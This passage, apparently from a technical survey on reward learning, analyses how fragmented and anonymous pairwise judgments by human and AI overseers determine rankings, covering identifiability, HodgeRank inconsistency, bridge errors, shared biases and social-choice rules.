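Yu and colleagues then prove identifiability in two steps. First, if each overseer's own comparisons connect all the outputs, unlimited data determine every overseer's scores except for their zero point. Second, those scores determine consensus, sensitivity and disagreement, except for the arbitrary sign of each trait, as long as the average scores are not all zero and no two traits explain exactly the same amount of disagreement.

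The consensus μ depends on how it is defined as well as on what is measured. Because μ averages logits, overseers with strong preferences count for more. Suppose one of three overseers prefers *x* to *y* by three logits, and the other two prefer *y* by one logit each. The consensus still puts *x* ahead by a third of a logit. Pooling the choices gives *x* only 49.7% of the wins, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would put *y* ahead. Adding or removing an overseer can also change μ. Sensitivity measures only how strongly an overseer follows this panel's average, so a sensitivity of 1.5 does not indicate quality.

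### How assigning overseers can reverse an order

Yu and colleagues illustrate the model with three answers to a coding task. One is correct but terse, one is polished but contains a subtle fatal bug, and one is incomplete. A coding expert and two generalists judge them. The expert's scores for the terse, polished and incomplete answers are 1, 0.5 and −1.5, and each generalist's are −0.5, 1.25 and −0.75. These scores imply the following gaps in logits:

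| Gap | Expert | Each generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Terse over polished | 0.5 | −1.75 |
| Terse over incomplete | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Polished over incomplete | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If all three overseers compare every pair equally often, the terse answer beats the polished one with probability

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5}} + \frac{2}{1+e^{1.75}}\right) \approx 0.306$$

A pooled fit therefore ranks the buggy answer first, and more data only make that ranking look more certain. Allowing for different sensitivities doesn't help, because all three overseers have a sensitivity of 1 and disagree only in taste. The full model's consensus also ranks the buggy answer first, but its output shows separately that the expert disagrees. A developer who wants working code then has to decide to use the expert's ordering instead of the consensus.

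When overseers see only part of the material, the same scores give a more troubling result, because the ranking depends on who compares which answers. Suppose the expert compares only the terse answer with the incomplete one, and the generalists compare only the polished answer with the incomplete one. The expert's gap is 2.5 logits and the generalists' is 2.0, so chaining the two comparisons through the incomplete answer puts the terse answer first by 0.5 logits. If they swap assignments, the expert places the polished answer 2.0 logits above the incomplete one and the generalists place the terse answer only 0.25 above it, so chaining puts the polished answer first by 1.75 logits.

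The overseers' preferences are the same in both cases, so the change in assignment alone reverses the order. Everyone in this example agrees on the gap between the polished and incomplete answers, so the order depends on who judges the terse one. The data show no sign of this problem, because each compared pair is a bridge, and a Bradley-Terry model can always match the results on a bridge.

Assigning overseers to pairs at random removes this dependence. Each pair's win rate then approaches the average over the panel, which is 31% for terse over polished, 68% for terse over incomplete and 88% for polished over incomplete. The polished answer ranks first whichever pairs the developer uses to link the three. That ranking is still wrong if the aim is correct code, but it is a stable description of what this panel prefers.

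### Overseers who see only part of the outputs

The main identifiability result does not cover the assignment example, because no overseer judged all three answers, and it does not cover most oversight data for the same reason. An appendix by Yu and colleagues deals with overseers whose own comparison graphs are disconnected, such as one who compares outputs 1, 2 and 3 only with one another, and likewise outputs 4, 5 and 6. The shift argument then applies to that overseer's own scores.

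The appendix restores identifiability by assumption. Assumption A7 requires the pooled graph of all overseers' comparisons to be connected. A6 requires that any small change the model allows in the scores would alter at least one observed log-odds. A8 restricts the search to a region in which the true parameters are the only best fit.

The assignment example satisfies A7 but fails A6. Three overseers judging three answers have six score differences, two per overseer. With one trait, the model allows any values for all six, but each overseer reveals only one. A connected pooled graph is therefore not enough here, though it would be if all overseers shared one standard.

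Counting parameters this way also reproduces the argument about shared outputs. Suppose two overseers judge *N* outputs between them, with *m* in common, and each overseer's comparisons connect all the outputs in their own set. Their comparisons determine *N* + *m* − 2 independent gaps. If the overseers differ only in sensitivity, there are *N* unknowns (*N* − 1 differences in quality and one ratio of sensitivities), so they need at least two shared outputs. Yu and colleagues illustrate the value of overlap with one overseer who compares outputs 1 and 2 and another who compares outputs 2 and 3. That gives two gaps for three unknowns, so this overlap by itself would not satisfy A6. If the model also includes one trait of disagreement, the number of unknowns rises to 2*N* − 2, so both overseers have to judge every output.

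Meeting the count is necessary for A6 but doesn't guarantee it. Yu and colleagues advise avoiding this setting unless data are very limited, because A6 and A8 are hard to verify.

### What anonymous judgments leave out

All these methods need a record of who made each comparison. Without one, a developer can't estimate any overseer's sensitivity or notice that the terse answer was shown only to generalists.

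Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly how much can be learned from anonymous forced choices between a single pair of outputs. Suppose overseers choose *x* over *y* in 70% of these choices. Even unlimited data could not distinguish three explanations: every overseer leans towards *x* and picks it 70% of the time; 70% of overseers always pick *x* and the rest always pick *y*; or 40% always pick *x*, while the other 60% see no difference and toss a coin.

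To state the general result, count a choice of *x* as +1 and a choice of *y* as −1, and let *m* be the average, which is 0.4 here. Let α be the share of responses that would have been a tie, a refusal or an abstention if the form had allowed it. Let τ be persistent disagreement, defined as the variance between different overseers' average answers. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous choices determine *m* but are compatible with every non-negative α and τ such that

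$$\alpha \le 1 - |m|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - m^2$$

Two changes to data collection recover the missing quantities. Letting overseers abstain reveals α, and asking the same overseer twice reveals τ, because τ/2 is the rate at which two different overseers disagree minus the rate at which one overseer gives different answers to the same question. For example, if overseers choose *x* 70% of the time overall, two different overseers disagree 42% of the time. If each overseer chooses *x* with 70% probability, one overseer asked twice also gives different answers 42% of the time. If instead 70% of overseers always choose *x* and the rest never do, an overseer asked twice always gives the same answer.

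The method assumes that the two answers are independent once the overseer's stable preference is accounted for. A person who remembers the first answer would violate this assumption, as would an AI judge that always breaks ties in favour of the response it reads first. The judge's bias would look like a firm preference.

The problem also affects whole preference profiles. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers overseers who score outputs by a weighted sum of features. Half of them have weights β and the other half have −β, so every pair of outputs splits 50–50. Anonymous comparisons therefore look the same whether these overseers have strong opposing views or no views.

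*Position*, a paper on aggregate preference optimization at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, measures the effect in a simulation. Two subgroups held opposing preferences over five attributes, and a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled data had weights close to zero. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the pooled choice probabilities (a typical error of about 9 percentage points) but 0.06 to 0.07 for the probabilities within each subgroup (about 25 points). The paper proposes that developers disclose subgroup composition, their estimates within each subgroup, the size of the identification gap, and how far the results depend on the assumed mixture.

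Pooled pairwise data can sometimes reveal both the sizes of conflicting subgroups and their preferences, although the paper also argues that no amount of it can. Zhang and colleagues proved that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry types is generically identifiable from anonymous pairs if there are at least five items, meaning that it is identifiable for all parameter values except a set of measure zero. Fewer items are not enough because two types with *n* items have 2*n* − 1 unknowns, including the share of each type, and each of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distinct pairs gives only one equation. Four items give six equations for seven unknowns, and five items give ten equations for nine.

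*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* distinguishes this generic property from strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions. Two equally large camps with exactly opposite views are one such exception, so the two results are compatible. However, the theorem by Zhang and colleagues is of little use for fragmented data because it uses the win rate for every pair among the same five or more items, which typical preference datasets do not provide. When camps are almost exactly opposed, small sampling errors could also produce large errors in the recovered types.

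Pooling comparisons can also hide a small group's serious objection. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which 90% of people score one response 0.5 and another 1, in logits, while the remaining 10% score them 0.5 and −10 because they find the second response offensive. The first response has the higher average score, 0.5 against −0.1, but the second wins about 56% of pooled comparisons because each comparison counts once, however strongly the person objects. If the 10% were specialists who recognised a dangerous instruction, the pooled order would hide what they knew. Ranking by average score would put the first response ahead, but it assumes that a logit means the same thing in both groups.

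Another example in the same paper shows that a pooled order can depend on which other responses are present. Half the population scores two responses 6 and 1, and the other half scores them 3 and 9. Direct preference optimization ranks responses by their average chance of beating a response from the pool, which puts the second response narrowly ahead. Adding a third response, which everyone scores 2 and nobody ranks first, puts the first response ahead of the second, with average chances of 0.62 and 0.55.

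### Why choices among three responses reveal more than pairs

Chidambaram and colleagues show that developers can recover some of this information without tracking overseers' identities, by asking them to choose the best of three responses. Suppose half the overseers score three responses 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them −2, 0 and 2. Comparisons between any two responses split 50–50, as they would if every overseer were indifferent. When choosing among all three, the first group picks the responses about 87%, 12% and 2% of the time, and the second group picks them about 2%, 12% and 87% of the time. The combined shares are 44%, 12% and 44%, whereas indifferent overseers would pick each response a third of the time.

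When overseers choose between two responses, the two camps depart from 50% by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the departures cancel when their choices are combined. When they choose among three, both camps avoid the middle response, so this effect remains in the combined choices. The less often overseers choose the middle response, the stronger the camps' opposing preferences must be.

The general result is a theorem that Fox and colleagues published in economics in 2012, which Chidambaram and colleagues apply to language models. One choice per person from a set of at least three, with infinitely many people, determines the whole distribution of weights β in the population. The theorem assumes that scores are linear in known features and imposes several further conditions:

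- Very large weights must be rare enough for the moments of the distribution to determine it. Most common distributions satisfy this.
- The features of the responses must vary freely over a region that includes zero.
- People's weights must be independent of which responses they see.

Assigning work by expertise violates the last condition. If only cardiologists see cardiology reports, we cannot infer from their choices how the rest of the population would judge those reports.

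Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion for a model in which an overseer's scores follow a joint normal distribution. Correlations in this model capture facts such as that people who like one response tend to like another. For any such model with at least three items, infinitely many others give the same probabilities for every pair. Best-of-three choices, by contrast, determine all the means and correlations once the zero point and overall scale are fixed. An identity explains what the third option adds:

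$$P(i \succ j \succ k) = P(j \succ k) - P(j \text{ is best of the three})$$

The right-hand side can be computed from only pairwise comparisons and best-of-three choices, but it gives the probability that one person would produce a given full ranking. Pairwise comparisons from different people cannot determine this probability.

Recovering the correlations from fragmented data requires many observations. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that to estimate them to within ε, every pair of items must appear together in a number of trios proportional to 1/ε². If two outputs never appear in the same trio, data from other trios cannot substitute for the missing observations. Their guarantee that an efficient method will succeed also needs a number of observations that grows with the 24th power of 1/γ, where γ here is a lower bound on the probability of any ordering of three items, so it shows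 that recovery is possible in principle more than that it is practical.

Three responses are not always enough, either. According to *MoPLEx* (2026), rankings of up to 2*k* − 1 responses can fail to identify a mixture of *k* types, so two types may require rankings of four responses and three types may require six. This is consistent with the theorem about choices among three, because that theorem relies on known features that vary from one trio to the next, which provides many different views of the same population. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that choices from trios generically identify two types if the trios come from a pool of at least four items.

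Trios also do not link groups of outputs that nobody has compared with each other. A choice among three outputs from one component still depends only on the differences between their scores, so the shift argument applies unchanged.

### When a few comparisons per overseer are enough

The case for pooling fragmented judgments is strongest when overseers' tastes vary in only a few ways. The parameter count for the model by Yu and colleagues looks much more favourable for larger panels than for two overseers. With 50 overseers, 100 outputs and one trait of disagreement, there are 294 unknowns. If each overseer judged only seven outputs, with comparisons that connect all seven, the panel would supply 300 independent gaps. Whether those gaps determine all the unknowns depends on which overseers judge which outputs.

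*One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) gives exact conditions for identifiability in a related model. Each output has *d* known features, and each overseer has an ideal point, the combination of features they would like best. Overseers prefer outputs closer to their ideal point. Their ideal points differ, but they share one measure of distance, which determines how much each feature and each combination of features matters.

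The shared measure has *D* = *d*(*d* + 1)/2 unknowns, and each ideal point has *d*. One overseer alone therefore needs at least *D* + *d* comparisons, while *K* overseers need an average of *d* + *D*/*K* each. With ten features, that is 65 comparisons for one overseer, or an average of 11 each for 55 overseers. The overseers' sets of outputs don't have to overlap, because the features put all outputs in the same space.

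These savings depend on several conditions. The panel needs at least *D* + *d* + 1 different outputs, or 66 in this example. Each overseer must make at least *d* comparisons, and the feature differences in those comparisons must span all *d* dimensions. Canal and colleagues give a counterexample in which all the necessary conditions hold but the answer is still not unique, though they also describe ways of choosing pairs that make it unique. Their exact counts assume that overseers report differences in distance without error. Ordinary choices contain less information, so they require more comparisons.

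Specialists fail the condition on feature differences because the feature that separates the specialties never varies within any one specialist's comparisons, as in the earlier example of cardiology and oncology reports. Large feature spaces are also a problem. If the features were the 4,096 numbers in a language model's internal state, each overseer would have to make at least 4,096 comparisons, and the panel would need more than eight million outputs.

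Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, assume that a few hidden features describe each item and that each user's score is a smooth function of them. The table of users' scores then has approximately low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns account for most of it, so data from many users can help fill in what one user has not judged. Fan and colleagues state that such collaborative learning is generally infeasible without some structure of this kind.

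Even when these methods succeed, they recover a separate ordering for each overseer. Combining those orderings into one still requires deciding how much each overseer's preferences should count, as in the coding example, and that cannot be determined from the comparisons.

Fan and colleagues also assume that every pair of items has the same chance of reaching a given user, and that no user receives far fewer pairs than the others. One application they suggest is peer review at large machine-learning conferences, where reviewers would compare randomly chosen pairs of papers. Conferences normally match papers to reviewers by expertise, and developers have the same reason to send medical transcripts to doctors. Random assignment would satisfy the equal-chance assumption, but many comparisons would then come from people poorly qualified to make them.

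## How inconsistent local judgments change the global ordering

Overseers' judgments can be jointly inconsistent even if each overseer is consistent. Suppose three overseers each judge one pair. The first prefers *a* to *b*, the second prefers *b* to *c*, and the third prefers *c* to *a*. Every ordering of the three outputs disagrees with at least one of them. Xiao, Shi and colleagues point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) that a reward model fitted to these three comparisons gives all three outputs the same score. Outputs *a* and *b* therefore tie, even though the only overseer who compared them preferred *a*.

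Asking each overseer to judge every pair might not remove inconsistencies. If one overseer ranks the outputs *a*, *b*, *c*, another *b*, *c*, *a*, and the third *c*, *a*, *b*, each ranking is consistent, but two of the three overseers prefer *a* to *b*, two prefer *b* to *c*, and two prefer *c* to *a*. This is called a Condorcet cycle. Cycles can also arise by chance. If the outputs are equally good and three overseers each judge a different pair by tossing a coin, their choices form a cycle a quarter of the time. A single AI judge can also produce a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model's choices may draw on several orderings that are each consistent but look incoherent when pooled. One comparison of each pair isn't enough to show which of these explanations is right.

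### How HodgeRank measures inconsistency

HodgeRank fits one set of scores to the comparisons and measures what the scores leave unexplained. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) introduced it in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. It starts by giving each compared pair a margin *Y*, the average strength with which overseers prefer output *j* to output *i*. The margin can be a difference in ratings, a difference in win rates, or the log-odds of the choices. It then finds the scores *s* that minimise

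$$\sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\,\big(s_j - s_i - Y_{ij}\big)^2$$

where *w* is usually the number of times overseers compared the pair. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so it is quick to solve even for large graphs.

The remainder for each pair is its margin minus the fitted difference in scores. At every output, the weighted remainders pulling its score up and down cancel, because otherwise changing that score would improve the fit. The remainders therefore behave like a current that flows around loops in the comparison graph without building up at any output. Jiang and colleagues split this flow into two parts. The curl part comes from triangles, which are sets of three outputs where overseers compared all three pairs. The harmonic part sums to zero around every triangle and appears only around longer loops. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six outputs in which every triangle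 is consistent but the outer loop is not.

If triangles fill every loop in the graph and the margins are consistent around each triangle, one set of scores fits all the margins. Triangles always fill every loop when overseers have compared every pair. They don't when groups of outputs are joined only by a few comparisons that share no outputs, because a loop that leaves one group through one of these comparisons and returns through another passes through at least four outputs. Counting cyclic trios, a common test of consistency, would miss any disagreement between these comparisons.

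Jiang and colleagues illustrate the curl part with six films from a Netflix dataset. When margins were based on which film each viewer rated higher, the global ranking left 30% of the squared margins unexplained. Most of the inconsistency involved *Witness* and *October Sky*, close competitors whose relative order changed with the type of margin. The coarser ranking stayed the same, with all three types of margin putting the same films fourth, fifth and sixth.

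The choice of margin also affects how inconsistent the judgments appear. Suppose preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and overseers prefer *a* to *b* 90% of the time and *b* to *c* 90% of the time. The model then implies that they prefer *a* to *c* 98.8% of the time. In log-odds, the first two margins add up to the third, so the judgments appear consistent. If the margin is instead the difference between the two outputs' win rates, as in the version of HodgeRank that *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives for ranking language models, the margins are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.976. The first two add up to 1.6, which exceeds the third by 0.624, so the same judgments appear inconsistent. Log-odds avoid this problem but are infinite when every comparison of a pair favors the same output.

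### A ring of four outputs

Suppose overseers compare four outputs in a ring: *w* with *x*, *x* with *y*, *y* with *z*, and *z* with *w*. They put *x* one unit above *w*, *y* one above *x*, and *z* one above *y*. In the last comparison, they put *z* only one unit above *w*, instead of the three implied by the first three comparisons. Going round the ring, the margins are 1, 1, 1 and −1, which sum to 2. The differences between any set of scores must sum to zero round a loop, so the fitted margins must total 2 less than the reported ones. With equal weights, least squares subtracts 0.5 from each.

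| Step round the ring | Margin | Fitted difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* to *x* | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x* to *y* | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *y* to *z* | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *z* to *w* | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The fitted scores for *w*, *x*, *y* and *z* are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. All four comparisons agree with this order from worst to best, so there is no preference cycle. The overseers disagree only about the distances between outputs, but that disagreement halves the fitted gap between each adjacent pair, which could change how these four outputs rank against others.

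If the last comparison instead puts *w* one unit above *z*, all four margins are 1 and their sum is 4. Each margin is then reduced by a full unit to 0, so every output ties. A panel that found the outputs equally good would produce the same tie, so the developer has to look at the remainders to tell the two cases apart.

A diagonal comparison helps locate the inconsistency. Suppose an overseer compares *w* with *y* in the first ring and puts *y* two units higher. The triangle *w*, *x*, *y* is then consistent, and the whole discrepancy of 2 is in the triangle *w*, *y*, *z*. The scores of *w*, *x*, *y* and *z* become 0, 0.75, 1.5 and 1.75. If the overseer puts *y* level with *w*, the discrepancy is in the triangle *w*, *x*, *y* instead, and the scores become 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.25. If the overseer puts *y* one unit higher, the comparison matches the earlier fit and the scores don't change, but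 each triangle has a discrepancy of 1. The diagonal comparison can also be wrong, so it narrows the search but doesn't prove which overseer made a mistake.

In the ring where every output tied, a diagonal comparison that favors *y* over *w* by 2 breaks the tie. Output *y* then ranks one unit above *w*, and *x* and *z* tie halfway between them.

### How far an error travels

A cycle among overseer A's outputs can change how they rank against B's. In the running example, a single cross-group pair put a2 1.5 logits above b2, which gave scores of 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5 for the *a*s and 2, 1 and 0 for the *b*s. Suppose A's choices now form a cycle of equal strength, with a1 over a2, a2 over a3 and a3 over a1. The three *a*s tie, and because the cross-group pair keeps a2 at 2.5, all three score 2.5. Output a3 therefore moves from below b1 to above it, although nobody changed a judgment about any *b*.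 The *b*s keep their order and spacing because no loop of comparisons connects them to the cycle.

An error does much more damage on a bridge, a comparison that is the only link between two groups of outputs. Suppose overseers have compared every pair once within each of two groups of 50 outputs, but only one pair across the groups. If the margin for that pair is wrong by *e*, all 2,500 cross-group differences are wrong by *e*, while the differences within groups don't change. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, but the remainder can't reveal this error because it is always zero on a bridge.

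The same error on a pair within a group has little effect on the scores. In a fully compared group of 50 outputs with equal weights, an output's score is the sum of its margins over the others divided by 50. An error of *e* therefore raises one output's score by *e*/50 and lowers the other's by *e*/50, changing their difference by 0.04*e*. The other 0.96*e* is left as a remainder on that pair, and the error also appears in all 48 triangles that contain the pair.

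Suppose the true scores in each group run from 0 to 4.9 in steps of 0.1, and a reviewer's queue holds the top ten transcripts. The correct queue contains five from each group. A one-logit error on the only bridge, in favour of the first group, fills the queue with transcripts from that group. The same error on a pair within a group moves no score by more than 0.02 relative to the other outputs in the group, and doesn't change the order.

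Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that the same property of the graph, called effective resistance, helps determine how precisely the Bradley-Terry model estimates the difference between two outputs. It is the electrical resistance there would be between the two outputs if every comparison were a one-ohm resistor. It is 1 for a bridge and 0.04 for two outputs in a group of 50 where every pair is compared. Their result concerns random error, which more comparisons reduce. Repeating the bridge comparison doesn't correct a mistake that the overseer makes every time.

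Adding bridges between different pairs of outputs reduces the effect of an error on any one bridge. With *k* separate bridges, an error of *e* on one shifts the cross-group differences by about *e*/*k*. With five bridges, the one-logit error in the queue example shifts them by about 0.2 logits, and the top ten contains six transcripts from the favoured group and four from the other. Each bridge after the first also closes a new loop, so *k* bridges provide *k* − 1 independent consistency checks.

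Two bridges are enough to detect an error but not to locate it, because each has a remainder of about *e*/2. With three bridges, two of which agree, the
faulty one has a remainder about twice as large as the others. Jiang and colleagues also describe a version of HodgeRank that minimises absolute remainders instead of squared ones. In this example, its result would match the two bridges that agree, and the faulty one would have no effect. With only two bridges, any offset between their two answers would fit equally well. Three separate bridges per pair of groups therefore seem a sensible minimum where one bad comparison is a serious concern.

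### Errors that linking overseers share

Extra bridges only protect against errors that differ from one bridge to another. Suppose the error on bridge *m* is *c* + *e*ₘ, where *c* is common to all of them. For outputs that are not themselves at the end of a bridge, the cross-group differences shift by

$$c + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} e_m$$

Adding bridges can average out the separate errors but does not reduce the shared error *c*. No check detects *c* either, because it has exactly the same effect on the comparisons as a real difference in quality between the groups. For example, a loop that crosses between the groups by one bridge and returns by another adds *c* once and subtracts it once, so it cancels.

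Shared errors are likely when AI models make the comparisons that link groups. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors of AI research agents may be more correlated than those of human researchers, because the agents share weights, training processes and data. The same reasoning applies to AI judges, and people share biases too. If one judge model makes all 20 cross-group comparisons and favours longer answers, and one group's answers are longer, then all 20 comparisons will be biased in the same direction, so they will agree closely and look reliable.

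A shared output can cause the same problem. If every link goes through output a1, and the linking overseers all overrate a1 because of its polished formatting, every link is wrong by the same amount. If each link used a different output, overrating a1 would affect only one link.

Developers can look for shared errors by having different kinds of overseers make the links, such as people and models from different developers. The loops reveal disagreements between their links, but overseers who agree may still share a bias. Linking overseers could also judge some pairs within each group. If length varies within the groups, comparing these judgments with other overseers' can expose a preference for length.

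### What Bradley-Terry fitting returns when no scores fit

The Bradley-Terry model also spreads inconsistency across the graph, but it measures the misfit differently. The earlier result that training finds the closest Bradley-Terry model follows from a formula for the average training loss, which Pukdee and colleagues prove equals

$$C + \sum_{\{i,j\}} q_{ij}\left[p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{\hat p_{ij}} + (1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-\hat p_{ij}}\right]$$

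Here *q* is the share of all comparisons that are between *i* and *j*, *p* is the true probability that overseers prefer *i* to *j*, and *p̂* is the probability the model gives for that preference. *C* doesn't depend on the scores. The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart *p* and *p̂* are and is zero only when they are equal.

When preferences are cyclic, the weights *q* can determine which output ranks first. Suppose two-thirds of overseers prefer *a* to *b*, two-thirds prefer *b* to *c*, and two-thirds prefer *c* to *a*. If they compare all pairs equally often, the outputs tie. If they compare *a* with *b* ten times as often as the other pairs, the scores are 0.59 for *a*, 0.29 for *c* and 0 for *b*. The model ranks *c* above *b*, although two-thirds of overseers prefer *b*. If they compare *b* with *c* most often instead, *b* ranks first.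 A developer can therefore change which output ranks first by changing how often each pair appears, even if no one's preferences change.

More data bring the estimated scores closer to those of the best-fitting model, but they cannot remove the gap between that model and the preferences. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 16 items. They altered a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that no scores could fit them exactly, but the closest Bradley-Terry model stayed the same. As the sample grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the typical error in the scores, measured against that closest model, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the choice probabilities fell from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, whereas with the unaltered preferences it fell to 2.8 points.

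A more detailed reward model doesn't remove the cycle either. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the excess loss into two parts, one from features too coarse to distinguish outputs that overseers treat differently, and one from preferences that no scores can fit. Richer features reduce the first but can increase the second, because outputs that used to look identical become separate alternatives that can form cycles. In the example of two-thirds majorities, the log-odds around the cycle sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, instead of zero. The best scores predict 50% for every pair, and the resulting loss is about 0.057 per comparison above the lowest possible. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

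### When the fitted order follows the majority

Even without a cycle, the fitted order can go against the majority. Suppose three of five overseers rank three outputs *a*, *b*, *c*, and the other two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. A majority prefers *a* to each of the others. But if all five compare every pair, *a* wins 60% of its comparisons and *b* wins 70%, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks *b* first.

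This happens because the best fit makes each output's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this fact back to Zermelo. When every output faces the same mix of opponents and has its own freely fitted score, the fit therefore ranks outputs by average win rate. This is the Borda rule from voting theory, which favours widely acceptable outputs over those with narrow majorities.

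The Borda rule is also sensitive to duplicates. Adding a near-copy of *c*, which overseers find exactly as good as *c*, to the cycle of two-thirds majorities breaks the tie. Output *b* now usually beats two opponents and *a* usually loses to two, so *b* ranks first and *a* last. This could easily happen in practice because language models often produce several versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a weighted loss that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, though someone still has to decide when two responses count as close.

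Xiao and colleagues identify a case in which the fitted ranking does match majority preferences. They assume that exactly one overseer judges each possible pair of responses to a prompt. The model then ranks responses by how many others they beat, so a response that beats all the others comes first, and if the results form a complete order, the model recovers it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training on human comparisons works well in practice. But the "majority" for each pair is a single vote. If 60% of the population prefers *a* to *b*, a randomly chosen overseer will still prefer *b* 40% of the time.

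When several overseers judge each pair, one proposal is to replace their votes with a single label for the majority's choice. This implements the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win, and it puts *a* first in the example with five overseers. It also treats a 60% majority the same as a unanimous one.

Neither result covers fragmented data, because both assume that overseers compare every pair. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) showed in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that a family of models including Bradley-Terry does not always follow the majority, and Xiao and colleagues note that the counterexample relies on unequal numbers of comparisons. For example, suppose 60% of overseers prefer *a* to *b*, 60% prefer *b* to *c*, and 55% prefer *a* to *c*. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted order is *a*, *b*, *c*, which matches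 every majority. But if *a* and *b* are in different groups linked only by *c*, no overseer compares them directly. The model then puts *b* 0.41 logits above *c* and *a* 0.20 above *c*, so it ranks *b* above *a*. Replacing the percentages with majority labels doesn't recover the correct order, because the labels only show that *a* and *b* both beat *c*.

Shared features can link groups that nobody compared, but a reward model that relies on them can also contradict even a unanimous judgment. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves this for linear rewards, and Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the counterexample in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. One overseer likes two features equally, and another dislikes the first feature and ignores the second. Most of the comparisons involve large differences, and with suitable numbers of votes the best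 fit rewards only the first feature. If one of two nearly identical outputs has slightly less of the first feature and somewhat more of the second, both overseers prefer it, but the model gives it the lower score. This happens because the comparisons with large differences dominate the loss, and an error on such a close pair adds almost nothing to it.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can persist with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of any fixed width of at least two. They also find that if comparisons point equally in all directions of the feature space and have the same length, linear rewards respect unanimity under suitable assumptions, though they may still go against a majority. Fragmented comparisons are unlikely to meet this condition, because specialists rarely see pairs that differ in the features separating their fields. According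 to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, training linear rewards on majority labels instead restores agreement with a consistent majority order but can still violate unanimity.

### Alternatives to a single score

If the preferences really are cyclic, a developer can keep the cycle instead of forcing it into scores. A maximal lottery chooses among outputs at random, with probabilities such that no other output or lottery beats it on average. For the cycle of two-thirds majorities, it gives each output a probability of one-third. If one output beats every other, the lottery always picks it. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to training a language model, with the goal of finding the model whose responses do best against those of its strongest rival.

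Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee than training on scores. Suppose overseers' utilities run from 0 to 1, and η measures how sharply their choices follow those utilities. For large η, the best possible average utility can be at least about η times the average utility of the response that a Bradley-Terry reward model scores highest. For Nash learning, the ratio is at most about η/2, the lowest that any method can guarantee when each overseer makes one comparison.

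A lottery suits a system that generates one response at a time, but a review queue needs an order. The Kemeny rule can provide one by picking the order that contradicts the fewest judgments. It always ranks an output first if that output beats every other, but Jiang and colleagues note that finding the Kemeny order is computationally intractable for large sets.

Other methods keep the scores and also model what the scores miss. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) adds a cyclic part to a Bradley-Terry reward model, and *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) does something similar using the same mathematics as HodgeRank. The latter models a preference for every pair, including pairs that nobody compared, so its cyclic part consists entirely of triangles. With separate groups, many of those triangles contain pairs without data.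 *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* instead recovers several orderings from the pooled choices, so a developer could see whether a tie results from two opposing views.

These methods also need information about how the groups compare. In the running example without any links, a maximal lottery over the six outputs depends on how often overseers would prefer a1 to b1. The lottery always picks a1 if they always prefer the *a*s to the *b*s, and b1 if they always prefer the *b*s.

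## Bounds on the cost of missing cross-group comparisons

A single cross-group comparison can make one ordering identifiable, but the ordering may still be very imprecise. Its precision depends on how many comparisons link the groups and where they sit in the comparison graph. The calculations in this section assume that all overseers share one standard, that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that errors are independent across comparisons. Any bias that the linking overseers share would add to the errors calculated here.

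### The Laplacian and effective resistance

The graph Laplacian is a square table that records how often overseers compared each pair. It has one row and one column per output. The diagonal entry for an output is the number of comparisons it took part in, and the entry for two different outputs is minus the number of times overseers compared them. Suppose the score of each output *i* changes by an amount *v*ᵢ, and let *n*ᵢⱼ be the number of comparisons between *i* and *j*. Then the Laplacian *L* satisfies

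$$v^\top L\, v = \sum_{\{i,j\}} n_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

The sum measures how much the change in scores would affect the comparisons. It is zero if *v* shifts all outputs in the same component by the same amount, which restates the shift argument in matrix form.

The smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian is always zero, because adding the same amount to every output's score doesn't affect any comparison. The second-smallest, λ₂, is the lowest value the sum can take when the changes in score average zero and their squares add up to 1. It measures how well the comparisons detect the change they are worst at detecting, and it is the simplest measure of connectivity.

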